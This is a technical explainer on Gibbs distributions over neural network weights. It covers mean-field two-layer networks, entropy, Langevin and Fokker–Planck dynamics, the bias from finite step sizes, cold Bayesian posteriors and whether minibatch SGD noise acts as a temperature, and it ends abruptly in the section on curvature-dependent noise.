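# Gibbs distributions over neural network weights: entropy-regularised training and the inverse temperature

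## Networks, weight distributions and entropy

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step so that the function's outputs fit a set of examples. If every step also includes random noise, the weights never settle, so it is natural to describe them after a long time with a probability distribution, which gives the chance of finding them near any particular value. When the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction, this is a Gibbs distribution, which physicists use to describe matter at a fixed temperature. Its density is proportional to exp(−β × energy), where the energy is the quantity that training reduces and β, the inverse temperature, is large when there is little noise.

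The Gibbs distribution also arises without noise, as the distribution over the weights with the smallest free energy. The free energy is the average energy minus a multiple of the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. Noise during training therefore has the same long-run effect as an entropy term in the objective. Stating this exactly takes some care, partly because the literature uses "distribution of the weights" for two different objects.

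### Loss, gradient descent and weight decay

Write θ for the weights and f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x. A loss function ℓ measures how far the output is from the correct answer y; the squared loss, for instance, is (y − f)². The training loss L(θ) is the average of ℓ over all the examples. Gradient descent lowers it by repeating the update

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where η is the step size, or learning rate. Computing the full gradient is expensive, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random batch of examples at each step. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, point out that the batch gradient is correct on average, so an SGD step is an ordinary gradient step plus a random error with mean zero. They also warn against confusing this error with Gaussian noise that someone adds on purpose. The batch error depends on the data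 and on the current weights, and it is stronger in some directions than in others. "Noisy gradient descent" here always means the deliberate kind.

Weight decay adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. The gradient of that term is λθ, so each step first shrinks the weights by a factor 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. Practitioners use weight decay to keep weights small. When the updates are noisy, it also stops the weights from drifting to infinity, which they could otherwise do because many losses flatten out far from the origin. The energy of a network is usually the loss plus this penalty.

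### A two-layer network as an average

Most of the exact theory concerns networks with a single hidden layer. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, write such a network as an average over its N neurons:

f(x; θ) = (1/N) [φ(x; θ₁) + … + φ(x; θ_N)], with φ(x; θᵢ) = aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Here σ is the activation, a fixed nonlinear function. Neuron i has input weights wᵢ, an offset bᵢ and an output weight aᵢ, which together form a vector θᵢ. For inputs with d coordinates, θᵢ has D = d + 2 entries, so the network has N × D weights.

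For a fixed N, the factor 1/N is only a convention, since one can absorb it into the activation, but the choice of scaling matters as N grows. Huang and Deng explain that with 1/√N instead, the neurons of a very wide network hardly move from their starting values. With 1/N, and a step size scaled up to match, the neurons move far and their arrangement comes to reflect the structure of the data. The theory of wide networks that leads to Gibbs distributions uses 1/N.

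### Two different "weight distributions"

Take a toy network with three neurons and one weight per neuron:

f(x) = ⅓ [tanh(θ₁x) + tanh(θ₂x) + tanh(θ₃x)].

Suppose a training run ends with the weights −1, 0.5 and 2, one per neuron. The neuron-level distribution, written ρ, puts a mass of one third on each of these values. It describes a single network, and is the distribution of the weight of a neuron picked at random from that network.

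Now repeat the training with fresh noise. The second run might end at (0.4, 2.1, −0.9), the third at (−1.1, 0.6, 1.8). Each run gives one point in three-dimensional space, and after many thousands of runs the points form a cloud. The distribution behind that cloud is the network-level distribution. It answers a different question: if I train once more, where will the whole weight vector end up? (One very long noisy run, sampled now and then, would trace out the same cloud.)

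From here on, "network-level distribution" means a distribution over complete weight vectors, and "neuron-level distribution" means a distribution over the weights of single neurons. For a network with a thousand neurons of a hundred weights each, the neuron-level distribution is on a 100-dimensional space and the network-level distribution is on a 100,000-dimensional one. In a very wide network, the neurons become nearly independent of each other, and the histogram of neurons in one run comes close to the distribution of a single neuron over many runs. This has been proved under certain conditions, and it is false for a network of three neurons.

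### The loss depends only on the neuron-level distribution

Listing the three neurons in another order, say (2, −1, 0.5), gives a different point in weight space but the same sum, and so the same network. The output needs nothing more than the neuron-level distribution:

f(x; ρ) = ∫ φ(x; θ) ρ(dθ).

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, put it briefly: "what matters is the distribution ρ, not the parameters". For the squared loss one can multiply out the square, as Mei and colleagues (2018) do, and obtain the expected loss, or risk, as a function of ρ:

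R(ρ) = E[y²] + 2 ∫ V(θ) ρ(dθ) + ∬ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ) ρ(dθ′),

where V(θ) = −E[y φ(x; θ)] and U(θ, θ′) = E[φ(x; θ) φ(x; θ′)]. V is low for a neuron whose output correlates with the right answer. U is high for a pair of neurons whose outputs rise and fall together, so two neurons that do the same work raise the risk.

This formula makes sense for any distribution, including a smooth density that no finite network can have. Little is lost by allowing these. Suppose ρ is the best distribution of all, and draw N neurons from it independently. A short calculation shows that the expected risk of the resulting network exceeds R(ρ) by

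(1/N) [∫ U(θ, θ) ρ(dθ) − ∬ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ) ρ(dθ′)].

Under mild conditions, then, the best N-neuron network is within a constant over N of the best distribution.

### Convex in the distribution, not in the weights

A function is convex if its value at a mixture of two points is never above the same mixture of its values. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, which makes convex functions easier to minimise. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, as the toy network shows. Suppose the network with weights (−1, 0.5, 2) gives the correct answers. The loss is then zero at these weights and at the reorderings (0.5, 2, −1) and (2, −1, 0.5). The average of these three weight vectors is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a network of three identical neurons. At x = 1 this network outputs 0.46, but the correct answer is 0.22. The loss is therefore zero at three points and positive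 at their average, which is impossible for a convex function.

Mixing distributions is a different operation. To mix ρ and ρ′ in proportions 1 − t and t, one keeps all the neurons of both networks where they are and changes only their shares. The output responds linearly:

f(x; (1 − t)ρ + tρ′) = (1 − t) f(x; ρ) + t f(x; ρ′).

If ℓ is convex in the output, as the squared and logistic losses are, the loss at the mixture is at most the corresponding weighted average of the losses. Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki give a version of this proof in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022). Weight decay preserves this convexity because the average of ‖θ‖² is linear in ρ. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) bases its analysis on the same fact for general convex losses. In the toy example, the three reorderings have the same neuron-level distribution,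 so mixing them leaves that distribution unchanged and the loss stays at zero.

Wide networks are not necessarily easy to train, as Mei and colleagues (2018) explain. Gradient descent moves neurons continuously, so it cannot remove a neuron in one place and create another far away. If the neurons occupy two separate regions and stay inside them, the fraction in each region never changes, however much a transfer would reduce the loss. In a simulation that showed a failure of this general kind, Mei and colleagues trained 800 neurons to separate two classes of Gaussian data that differ only in their spread, using an activation that first falls and then rises. Training from two starting distributions, one four times as wide as the other, led to two different end points, one with low risk and one with high risk.

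Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, specifies that the convexity is the ordinary kind, along mixtures of weight distributions. Convexity along paths that transport the neurons would be a separate and much stronger assumption. Gaussian noise helps because it can move a neuron anywhere, though slowly.

### Entropy

The differential entropy of a distribution with density ρ is

H(ρ) = −∫ ρ(θ) log ρ(θ) dθ,

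with natural logarithms. It is the average of −log ρ, so it is low when the weights sit where the density is high. For a uniform distribution on an interval of width w the density is 1/w and the entropy is log w.

The Gaussian is the case worth working through. In D dimensions, with centre m and standard deviation s in every direction,

−log ρ(θ) = ‖θ − m‖²/(2s²) + (D/2) log(2πs²).

The average of ‖θ − m‖² is Ds², so the first term averages to D/2 and

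H = D log s + (D/2) log(2πe).

The entropy depends on the spread s but not on the centre. Halving s lowers it by log 2, about 0.69, for each dimension. In one dimension the entropy is 1.42 at s = 1, 0.73 at s = ½, 0.03 at s = ¼ and −0.66 at s = ⅛. It can be negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

Each further halving of s lowers the entropy by the same amount, so the entropy has no lower bound. When s reaches zero, the distribution becomes a point mass, which has no density. The entropy integral is then undefined, and authors set its value to −∞ by convention. Mei and colleagues (2018) do this for singular distributions, and Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, equivalently set the negative entropy to +∞.

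Under this convention, the neuron-level distribution of any finite network consists of N point masses, so its entropy is −∞. An entropy term in a training objective must therefore refer to either the network-level distribution of a finite network, which noise spreads into a proper density, or the smooth neuron-level distribution of an infinitely wide network. *Improved Particle Approximation Error for Mean Field Neural Networks* (Nitanda, 2024) gives both objectives. N independent neurons with density ρ have joint entropy N × H(ρ), so the network-level free energy divided by N is comparable to the neuron-level free energy.

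Entropy measures spread relative to a chosen set of coordinates, so it depends on the units of the weights. Measuring every weight in thousandths adds log 1000 per dimension. Shang and colleagues note that such a rescaling adds the same constant for every distribution, so the minimiser of the free energy stays the same. A nonlinear change of variables, such as describing a positive weight by its logarithm, shifts the entropy by an amount that depends on where the distribution lies, so the minimiser changes.

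### Relative entropy

Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions:

KL(ρ‖π) = ∫ ρ(θ) log(ρ(θ)/π(θ)) dθ.

The relative entropy KL(ρ‖π) is never negative, and it is zero only when ρ and π are the same distribution. To prove this, put u = π/ρ in the inequality log u ≤ u − 1, which holds for every positive u, to get −KL(ρ‖π) ≤ ∫(π − ρ) dθ = 0. The non-negativity of relative entropy is the main tool for showing that Gibbs distributions minimise free energy. Relative entropy also does not depend on the choice of units, because a change of coordinates multiplies ρ and π by the same factor.

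If π is a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation s₀, expanding the logarithm gives

KL(ρ‖π) = −H(ρ) + (average of ‖θ‖²)/(2s₀²) + a constant.

Penalising this relative entropy thus combines an entropy term with weight decay. The free energy in *Function approximation by neural nets in the mean-field regime* (2020) has this form, and *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* allows more general reference distributions in place of the Gaussian. In both papers the temperature multiplies the whole penalty, so lowering the noise with a fixed reference distribution also weakens the weight decay. Below, weight decay has a separate coefficient λ, so its strength does not change as the noise vanishes.

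### Notation

Notation for almost every quantity differs between papers in this field. Here β is the inverse temperature and T = 1/β is the temperature. The free energy is the average energy minus T × H, where H is the entropy, which is large for spread-out distributions. The symbol λ always means weight decay, and ρ always means a neuron-level distribution. Noise of temperature T has variance 2T per unit of time when the drift is minus the gradient of the energy. Other papers write the temperature as τ, σ²/2 or λ.

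Factors of 2 and N can cause confusion even after translation. The update rule in Mei and colleagues (2018) has noise with half the variance that their Gibbs density requires, and the 2019 paper has the same mismatch. The β used here is the one in the Gibbs density. If the energy of a whole network is its loss plus weight decay averaged over its N neurons, moving one neuron changes that energy only by an amount of order 1/N, so a neuron-level inverse temperature β corresponds to a network-level inverse temperature Nβ, as in Nitanda's formulas.

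*Continuous-time Online Learning via Mean-Field Neural Networks* (2026) is probably the easiest paper to misread, because its β is the temperature rather than the inverse temperature, so a large β means a lot of noise.

| Source | Its symbol for T = 1/β | Other symbols to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues (2018) | 1/β | the energy contains half the squared loss |
| Mei and colleagues (2019) | τ/D | D is the number of weights per neuron |
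| *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* | σ²/2 | H is relative entropy; weight decay scales with σ²/2 |
| Chizat | τ | H is minus the entropy; ρ is a log-Sobolev constant, which sets the speed of convergence |
| Nitanda and colleagues | λ | λ′ is weight decay and multiplies ‖θ‖² without the ½ |
| Nitanda | λ | λ/N at network level |
| Shang and colleagues | λ | N is the number of training examples |
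| Huang and Deng | λ | Ent is minus the entropy |
| *Function approximation by neural nets in the mean-field regime* | τ/β | τ alone is not the temperature |
| *Continuous-time Online Learning via Mean-Field Neural Networks* | β | large β means high temperature |

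## Why noisy gradient descent settles into a Gibbs distribution

Consider one finite network with M weights in all. From here on, L(θ) stands for its whole energy, weight decay included, and this function stays fixed throughout training. The free energy of a network-level density p is

F(p) = ∫ L(θ) p(θ) dθ − T H(p), with T = 1/β.

We can derive the Gibbs density by finding the p that minimises the free energy, without considering training. We can also derive it by following the weights through a long run of noisy updates, and this derivation doesn't use entropy.

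### The density with the smallest free energy

The average energy is lowest with all the mass on the best weights, while the entropy grows as the mass spreads out. The minimiser is a compromise, and a Lagrange multiplier finds it. Since p must integrate to one, add c(∫ p dθ − 1) to the free energy and require that the sum does not change, to first order, when p changes slightly at any single θ. The derivative with respect to the value p(θ) gives

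L(θ) + T log p(θ) + T + c = 0.

Solving for p(θ) gives a constant times exp(−βL(θ)), and the constraint fixes the constant:

p*(θ) = exp(−βL(θ))/Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−βL(θ)) dθ.

This finds a point where F is stationary, which might not be a minimum. To settle that, take the logarithm of p* and rearrange it as L = −T log p* − T log Z. Putting this into the free energy of an arbitrary p gives

F(p) = T ∫ p log p dθ − T ∫ p log p* dθ − T log Z = −T log Z + T × KL(p‖p*).

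Since relative entropy is positive except at p = p*, where it is zero, p* has the lowest possible free energy, −T log Z. The free energy of any other density is higher by T times its relative entropy to p*. Physicists call this the Gibbs variational principle.

The proof assumes nothing about L except that Z is finite, so the free energy has a single minimiser even if L has many separate local minima. Wibisono (2018) points out in *Sampling as optimization in the space of measures* that relative entropy has no other stationary point, even when the target density has many peaks.

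### From noisy steps to Langevin dynamics

Noisy gradient descent repeats the update

θ ← θ − s∇L(θ) + √(2s/β) g,

where s is the step size (η in the previous section) and g is a fresh vector of M independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, analyse this update with one change: they allow a minibatch estimate in place of the exact gradient.

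The square root keeps the noise in proportion as the steps get smaller. A stretch of time t contains t/s steps. Their noise terms are independent, so the variances add up to (t/s) × (2s/β) = 2t/β in each coordinate, whatever the value of s. If the noise were proportional to s instead, its total variance would shrink along with s, and the limit would be plain gradient descent. With the square root, letting s go to zero gives Langevin dynamics,

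dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2/β) dW,

where W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose displacement over a time t is Gaussian with variance t in each coordinate.

### The equation for the density

A single noisy path never comes to rest, but the density p of the weights at time t can. Vempala and Wibisono (2019), in *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, give a short derivation of its equation of motion for T = 1, and the general case is no harder. Pick any smooth function φ of the weights that vanishes far from the origin, and follow its average. Over a short time s the weights move by δ = −s∇L + √(2sT) g, and a Taylor expansion gives

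φ(θ + δ) ≈ φ(θ) + δ·∇φ + ½ δᵀ(∇²φ) δ.

Now average over the noise. The term linear in g drops out because g has mean zero. The term quadratic in g survives: the coordinates of g are independent with variance 1, so it averages to sTΔφ, where the Laplacian Δφ is the sum of the second derivatives of φ. The remaining terms are negligible compared with s. The average of φ therefore changes at the rate

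∫ p (−∇L·∇φ + TΔφ) dθ.

Integration by parts moves the derivatives from φ onto p. Since φ was arbitrary, p must satisfy

∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇L) + TΔp,

which is the Fokker–Planck equation. (Vempala and Wibisono call this derivation heuristic and leave the rigorous version to textbooks.)

The right-hand side is minus the divergence of a probability current,

J = −p∇L − T∇p.

The current at θ is the rate and direction of probability flow there. It is the sum of the downhill drift from the gradient and diffusion, which carries probability from regions of high density to regions of low density. For the Gibbs density, ∇p* = −βp*∇L, so T∇p* = −p*∇L and the two parts cancel at every point. Once the weights have the density exp(−βL)/Z, they keep it, although individual weight vectors go on moving.

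### Steepest descent of the free energy

So far only the formula connects the two arguments. The link between them is that Langevin dynamics lowers the free energy at every moment. Differentiate F along the Fokker–Planck equation, integrate by parts, and use the fact that J = −p∇(L + T log p). The result is

dF/dt = −∫ |J|²/p dθ.

The right-hand side is never positive, and it is zero only when the current vanishes everywhere. A stationary density therefore has no current, so ∇ log p = −β∇L. Integrating this gives p*, so the Gibbs density is the only stationary density.

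Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1998), in *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation*, proved the stronger result that a density evolving under the Fokker–Planck equation follows the steepest descent of its free energy. Steepness here is relative to the Wasserstein distance between densities. This distance is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that probability must move to turn one density into the other.

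Their construction works in discrete time. Given the current density p_old, the next one is the p that minimises

½ (Wasserstein distance from p_old to p)² + h F(p),

where h is the length of the time step. The first term penalises large moves, and the second rewards a low free energy. Jordan and colleagues show that each step has exactly one solution and that, as h goes to zero, the sequence converges to the solution of the Fokker–Planck equation. It may help to set T = 0 and start from a single weight vector θ_old. The rule then minimises ½‖θ − θ_old‖² + hL(θ), whose solution satisfies θ = θ_old − h∇L(θ). This is gradient descent with the gradient taken at the end of the step rather than at its start. Langevin dynamics extends the same rule from points to densities, with the free energy in place of the energy.

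If L is instead constant, only the noise moves the weights. The Fokker–Planck equation then describes pure diffusion, and −T × H decreases. This makes precise the old idea that, as Jordan and colleagues put it, "diffusion arises from the tendency of the system to maximize entropy". It is also why noise during training acts like an entropy term in the objective.

This reading depends on how distance between densities is measured. Jordan and colleagues recall that pure diffusion is also the steepest descent of a different functional, ½∫|∇p|² dθ, when distance is measured by the squared difference between densities. Entropy enters only with the Wasserstein distance, which is the natural choice for training because it extends the Euclidean distance between weight vectors that gradient descent already uses.

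The formula for J shows that probability moves with velocity −∇L − T∇ log p, so the entropy term acts like a force pushing each weight vector towards regions of lower probability density. Some training methods use this force directly. The comparison in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) includes one that trains a set of networks side by side without noise and estimates the force from how close together the networks are.

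### A quadratic energy, worked out

For the loss L(θ) = kθ²/2, with a single weight θ and curvature k, the Gibbs density is proportional to exp(−βkθ²/2), which is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/(βk). With k = 2 and β = 100, the variance is 0.005, so the weight is typically about 0.07 from the minimum.

Langevin dynamics gets there as follows. The gradient is kθ, so the drift shrinks the variance v at the rate 2kv, and the noise adds 2/β per unit time:

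dv/dt = −2kv + 2/β.

The variance settles at v = 1/(βk), whatever its starting value. Minimising the free energy gives the same variance without using the dynamics. A Gaussian of variance v centred at the minimum has average energy kv/2 and entropy ½ log v plus a constant, so its free energy is kv/2 − (T/2) log v plus a constant. This is smallest at v = T/k = 1/(βk).

The actual update takes steps of finite size. Each one multiplies θ by (1 − sk) and adds noise of variance 2s/β, so the variance settles where

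v = (1 − sk)² v + 2s/β.

Solving for v gives

v = 1/(βk(1 − sk/2)).

With s = 0.1 the variance is 0.0056 instead of 0.0050, about 11 per cent too large, and longer training does not remove the excess. The formula holds for sk < 2. Beyond that, each gradient step lands farther from the minimum than it started, and the variance grows without limit. Chok (2026) derives the same result for k = β = 1 in *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers*.

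### The bias of a finite step

The excess arises because the update adds too much noise. An exact Langevin step of duration 0.1 would multiply θ by e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.819 and add noise of variance 0.00165, whereas the update multiplies θ by 0.8 and adds noise of variance 0.002. In the exact process, the gradient shrinks the early part of the noise before the step ends. The update also shrinks the weight slightly too much, but this effect is smaller than that of the extra noise.

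Wibisono gives a more general explanation of the bias. Each update takes a gradient step, which lowers the average energy, and adds Gaussian noise, which follows diffusion exactly and raises the entropy. The bias arises because the gradient step is a crude approximation while the noise step is exact, so a density that is stationary for the combined flow need not be stationary when the two steps are applied in turn. Wibisono argues that finite steps alone don't explain the bias, since plain gradient descent also takes finite steps and still ends exactly at the minimum. A suitably matched pair of approximations would preserve p*, but the matching step for the entropy has no practical implementation outside Gaussian cases.

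In a network, both the curvature and the bias differ between directions. The values below are for β = 100 and s = 0.1.

| Curvature k | Gibbs variance 1/(βk) | Variance of the noisy updates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05000 | 0.05051 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.00500 | 0.00556 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.00100 | 0.00200 | 2 |
| 18 | 0.00056 | 0.00556 | 10 |
| 20 or more | 0.00050 or less | no limit | – |

The direction with k = 18 has nine times the curvature of the one with k = 2, yet the updates spread the weights equally in both. A finite step size s therefore acts like a higher temperature, T/(1 − sk/2), which depends on the curvature in each direction. No single corrected β describes the result unless all the curvatures are equal or s is small compared with 1/k in the direction of highest curvature.

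The bias also grows with the number of weights. For the example with sk = 0.2, the formula of Vempala and Wibisono gives a relative entropy of only 0.0029 between the actual distribution and the Gibbs distribution. But the relative entropies of independent directions add up, so 100,000 such weights have a total of about 288. For non-quadratic energies, Vempala and Wibisono prove an upper bound proportional to the step size times the number of weights. They assume that the gradient does not change too fast and that p* has a positive log-Sobolev constant, but they do not require convexity.

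How much this total bias matters depends on what one wants to estimate. *Convergence of Unadjusted Langevin in High Dimensions* (2024) notes that existing analyses require smaller steps as the dimension grows, while molecular simulations use steps of a few femtoseconds whatever the size of the system. Its explanation is that the bias in a few chosen coordinates can stay small even when the bias of the whole distribution is large. A neural network's output depends on all its weights, so it is less clear how much this helps for networks.

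Exact formulas are rare outside the quadratic case. Researchers use short Langevin runs to probe the shape of the loss around a trained network, and *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) addresses the step-size bias in these probes. It computes the widened distribution exactly for quadratic energies but finds no closed form for singular ones, where the loss near its minimum is flatter than any quadratic in some directions, as is usually the case for neural networks.

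The simplest remedy is a smaller step, which requires more steps to cover the same time. Another is the Metropolis correction, which rejects some proposed steps at random, with probabilities that make p* exactly stationary. It needs the energy as well as the gradient, which for a network means a pass over all the training data at every step. Chok considers the uncorrected method reasonable for very large models, provided one checks that the conclusions stay the same at several step sizes. An improvement by Leimkuhler and Matthews takes less computation. It replaces the noise g in each step with the average of the current and previous g. For the quadratic energy, this makes the variance exactly 1/(βk) at any stable step size.

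### What the result assumes

The dynamic argument needs an energy with a gradient, and its proofs usually assume that the gradient changes at a bounded rate. Networks with the ReLU activation, max(0, z), violate these conditions because their loss has kinks. The static argument doesn't need either condition.

Both arguments need a finite partition function Z, but Z can be infinite even for ordinary networks. If the loss never exceeds some number C and there is no weight decay, then exp(−βL(θ)) is at least exp(−βC) everywhere, so its integral over the unbounded weight space is infinite. For example, the toy network of three tanh neurons has outputs between −1 and 1, so its squared loss is bounded on any fixed data set. It therefore has no Gibbs distribution at any temperature, and its weights drift away forever under noisy training. Jordan and colleagues also cover this case, in which the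 free energy still falls along the flow but there is no Gibbs density for the flow to reach.

An unbounded loss does not guarantee that exp(−βL) has a finite integral either. A network with two weights, f(x) = a·w·x, trained on the single example x = y = 1, has loss L = (1 − aw)². For fixed nonzero a, the integral of exp(−βL) over w is √(π/β)/|a|, and the integral of this over a diverges. It diverges because of a symmetry. Doubling a and halving w leaves the network unchanged, so the set of good weights extends to infinity.

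Weight decay cures both examples. If the loss is never negative and the energy includes (λ/2)‖θ‖², then

Z ≤ ∫ exp(−βλ‖θ‖²/2) dθ = (2π/(βλ))^(M/2),

which is finite for every positive λ. Raginsky and colleagues assume a related property called dissipativity: far from the origin, the gradient must point outward strongly enough that a descent step leads back. From this they derive a quadratic lower bound on the energy, which makes Z finite. They also show that weight decay enforces the property whenever the slope of the original loss is bounded.

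With an unmodified gradient, the noise must be Gaussian and equally strong in every direction and at every point. If its strength differs between the directions of a quadratic energy, each direction settles at its own temperature. If the temperature T(θ) varies along a single weight, the current vanishes for a density proportional to (1/T) exp(−∫ L′/T dθ), which puts extra probability where the noise is weak. The noise strength can differ between directions if the gradient is multiplied by a matching matrix. The dynamics dθ = −C∇L dt + √(2C/β) dW, which Chok gives for β = 1, still have the stationary density exp(−βL)/Z when C is a fixed positive definite matrix. Minibatch noise generally satisfies none of these conditions, and the gradient is not multiplied by a matching matrix.

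Finally, training must be long enough, and the steps must be small compared with the total training time. Raginsky and colleagues bound the Wasserstein distance between the noisy updates and the Langevin path by a quantity proportional to the elapsed time and to s^(1/4), while the distance between the Langevin path and the Gibbs distribution shrinks exponentially with time. One can therefore choose a long enough training time first, then a small enough step for that time. The analysis allows minibatch gradients because the Gaussian noise is added to them, and Raginsky and colleagues suggest batches of at least 1/s examples to keep the minibatch error minor.

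### Gibbs distributions and Bayesian posteriors

Bayesian statistics also produces distributions over weights, and they have the same exponential form. One starts with a prior, a distribution over the weights chosen before seeing any data, and a likelihood, the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the observed answers. The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, write it as exp(−U(θ)) with

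U(θ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) − log p(θ),

where the sum runs over the n training examples and p(θ) is the prior. Dividing U by n gives a mean loss plus a regulariser, which is the usual training objective for a classifier. So if L is that objective, the posterior is exp(−nL)/Z, the Gibbs distribution at β = n.

For the Gibbs distribution to match the Bayesian posterior, the energy must meet two conditions in addition to the one on β. The loss must be the negative logarithm of a probability, as a classifier's cross-entropy loss is, and the regulariser must come from a prior. At β = n, weight decay (λ/2)‖θ‖² corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(nλ) for each weight, which gives a standard deviation of 0.2 for 50,000 examples and λ = 0.0005. Training without weight decay corresponds to a flat prior over an infinite space, which is not a probability distribution. This is the normalisation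 problem in Bayesian terms. The derivation of the Gibbs distribution works for any β and any energy with finite Z, so training on 50,000 examples at β = 100 still gives a valid Gibbs distribution, but it is far broader than the posterior.

With the squared loss, changing β amounts to changing one's assumptions about the noise and the weights. The factor exp(−β × mean squared error) is the likelihood of a model whose answers carry Gaussian noise of variance n/(2β), and weight decay corresponds to a prior of variance 1/(βλ). Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, show similarly that in Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method that puts a prior directly on functions, every positive temperature gives a valid posterior under some modified prior. Classification has no direct equivalent, because class probabilities raised to a power no longer sum to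 one, and the factor needed to normalise them depends on the weights.

Papers on Bayesian neural networks measure temperature on a different scale. They sample from a density proportional to exp(−U/T_post), so T_post = n/β, and T_post = 1 gives the posterior itself. A "cold posterior" has T_post < 1, which means β > n. Wenzel and colleagues explain that this is equivalent to counting every training example 1/T_post times and using a narrower prior. Cheng and colleagues mention that some papers cool only the likelihood. In the notation used here, cooling both the likelihood and the prior raises β at fixed λ, whereas cooling only the likelihood raises β and lowers λ so that βλ stays the same.

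If the model and the prior were right, T_post = 1 should give the best predictions, but whether it does has long been disputed. Wenzel and colleagues trained an image classifier and a text classifier with Langevin-type methods. The image classifier improved markedly once T_post fell below 1/10, and at 10⁻⁴ it still beat both the posterior (T_post = 1) and a single network trained with SGD. The text classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. On synthetic data drawn from the model's own prior, T_post = 1 was best. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), which used a more accurate sampler, attributes the benefit of cooling largely to data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). Augmentation cannot be the whole explanation, because Cheng and colleagues left it out and still found that some methods predicted much better at T_post below 1. Across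 four priors and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ on three image data sets, the choice of prior made little difference, but the choice of approximation did. Cooling helped most in methods that approximate the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight, so at least part of their gain may come from correcting a poor approximation.

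## Whether minibatch noise acts as a temperature

People seldom add Gaussian noise when they train a network. The usual reason for applying the free-energy picture to ordinary training is that SGD has its own noise. Treating that noise as a temperature requires it to be equally strong in every direction and at every point, and to stay large enough to matter as the steps get small. None of these conditions holds in general.

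### Step size over batch size

SGD with step size η and batches of B examples moves the weights by −η times the average gradient over the batch. Write C(θ) for the covariance matrix of the gradient of one randomly chosen example. The average over B independent examples has covariance C/B, so each step carries an error with covariance η²C/B. A unit of training time contains 1/η steps, whose errors add up to a covariance of ηC/B. Langevin noise has variance 2T per unit of time in every direction. If C is σ² times the identity matrix, the two agree when

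T = ησ²/(2B).

This is the origin of the common rule that the temperature of SGD is proportional to step size over batch size. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, spell out what the rule needs. The batch must be large enough for the central limit theorem to make its error roughly Gaussian, yet small compared with the data set, and the step must be small enough for a continuous-time equation to describe the updates. To get from there to a Gibbs density they also assume that C is the same multiple of the identity everywhere, that η/B is vanishingly small and that training lasts exponentially long. They call these last assumptions too restrictive to carry over directly to practical training. (The temperature in their printed density is four times the one above, which does not match their own continuous-time equation.)

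Their experiments support a weaker claim, that runs with the same ratio of learning rate η to batch size B behave alike. They trained VGG11, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The learning curves for η = 0.001 with B = 128 and for η = 0.005 with B = 640 nearly coincided. When they moved to a larger batch, scaling η in proportion to B matched the small-batch curve better than scaling it with √B. The matching curves are no evidence for a Gibbs density, though. Whatever the noise covariance C, η and B enter the continuous-time equation only through their ratio, so runs with the same ratio should behave alike even if the noise is far from isotropic. Huang and Deng add that scaling η in proportion to B ignores momentum, which multiplies the temperature by 1/(1 − m) for momentum m, and that it breaks down for large batches.

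Yokoi and Sato (2019), in *Bayesian Interpretation of SGD as Itô Process*, prove that noise with the right mean and variance leads to the same continuous-time process as Gaussian noise, even if it is skewed, as long as the variance is finite. The error in averages is of order √η.

### Noise that follows the curvature

Consider a loss with two weights and very different curvatures,

L(θ) = ½(100θ₁² + θ₂²).

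Let the gradient of one example have variance c along a direction of curvature k. The temperature in that direction is then ηc/(2B), so by the quadratic result of the previous section the variance v of the weight settles at

v = ηc/(2Bk).

With η = 0.001 and B = 5, the factor η/(2B) is 0.0001.

| Noise variance c | v for curvature 100 | v for curvature 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in both directions | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 1:100 |
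| equal to the curvature | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1:1 |

The Gibbs density exp(−βL)/Z has variances in the ratio 1:100 at every β, so no inverse temperature describes the bottom row. The steep direction has the variance that belongs to T = 0.01, and the flat one the variance that belongs to T = 0.0001. (The finite step widens the steep direction by a further 5 per cent, so the variances are equal only to leading order.)

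Noise proportional to the curvature arises even in linear regression with the loss ½(y − θ·x)². The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H, is the average of xxᵀ. At the minimum, the gradient of one example is −rx, where r is the residual. If the residuals are independent of the inputs and have variance σ², the covariance of these gradients is σ² times the average of xxᵀ, which is σ²H. Inputs with standard deviations 10 and 1 produce the curvatures 100 and 1.

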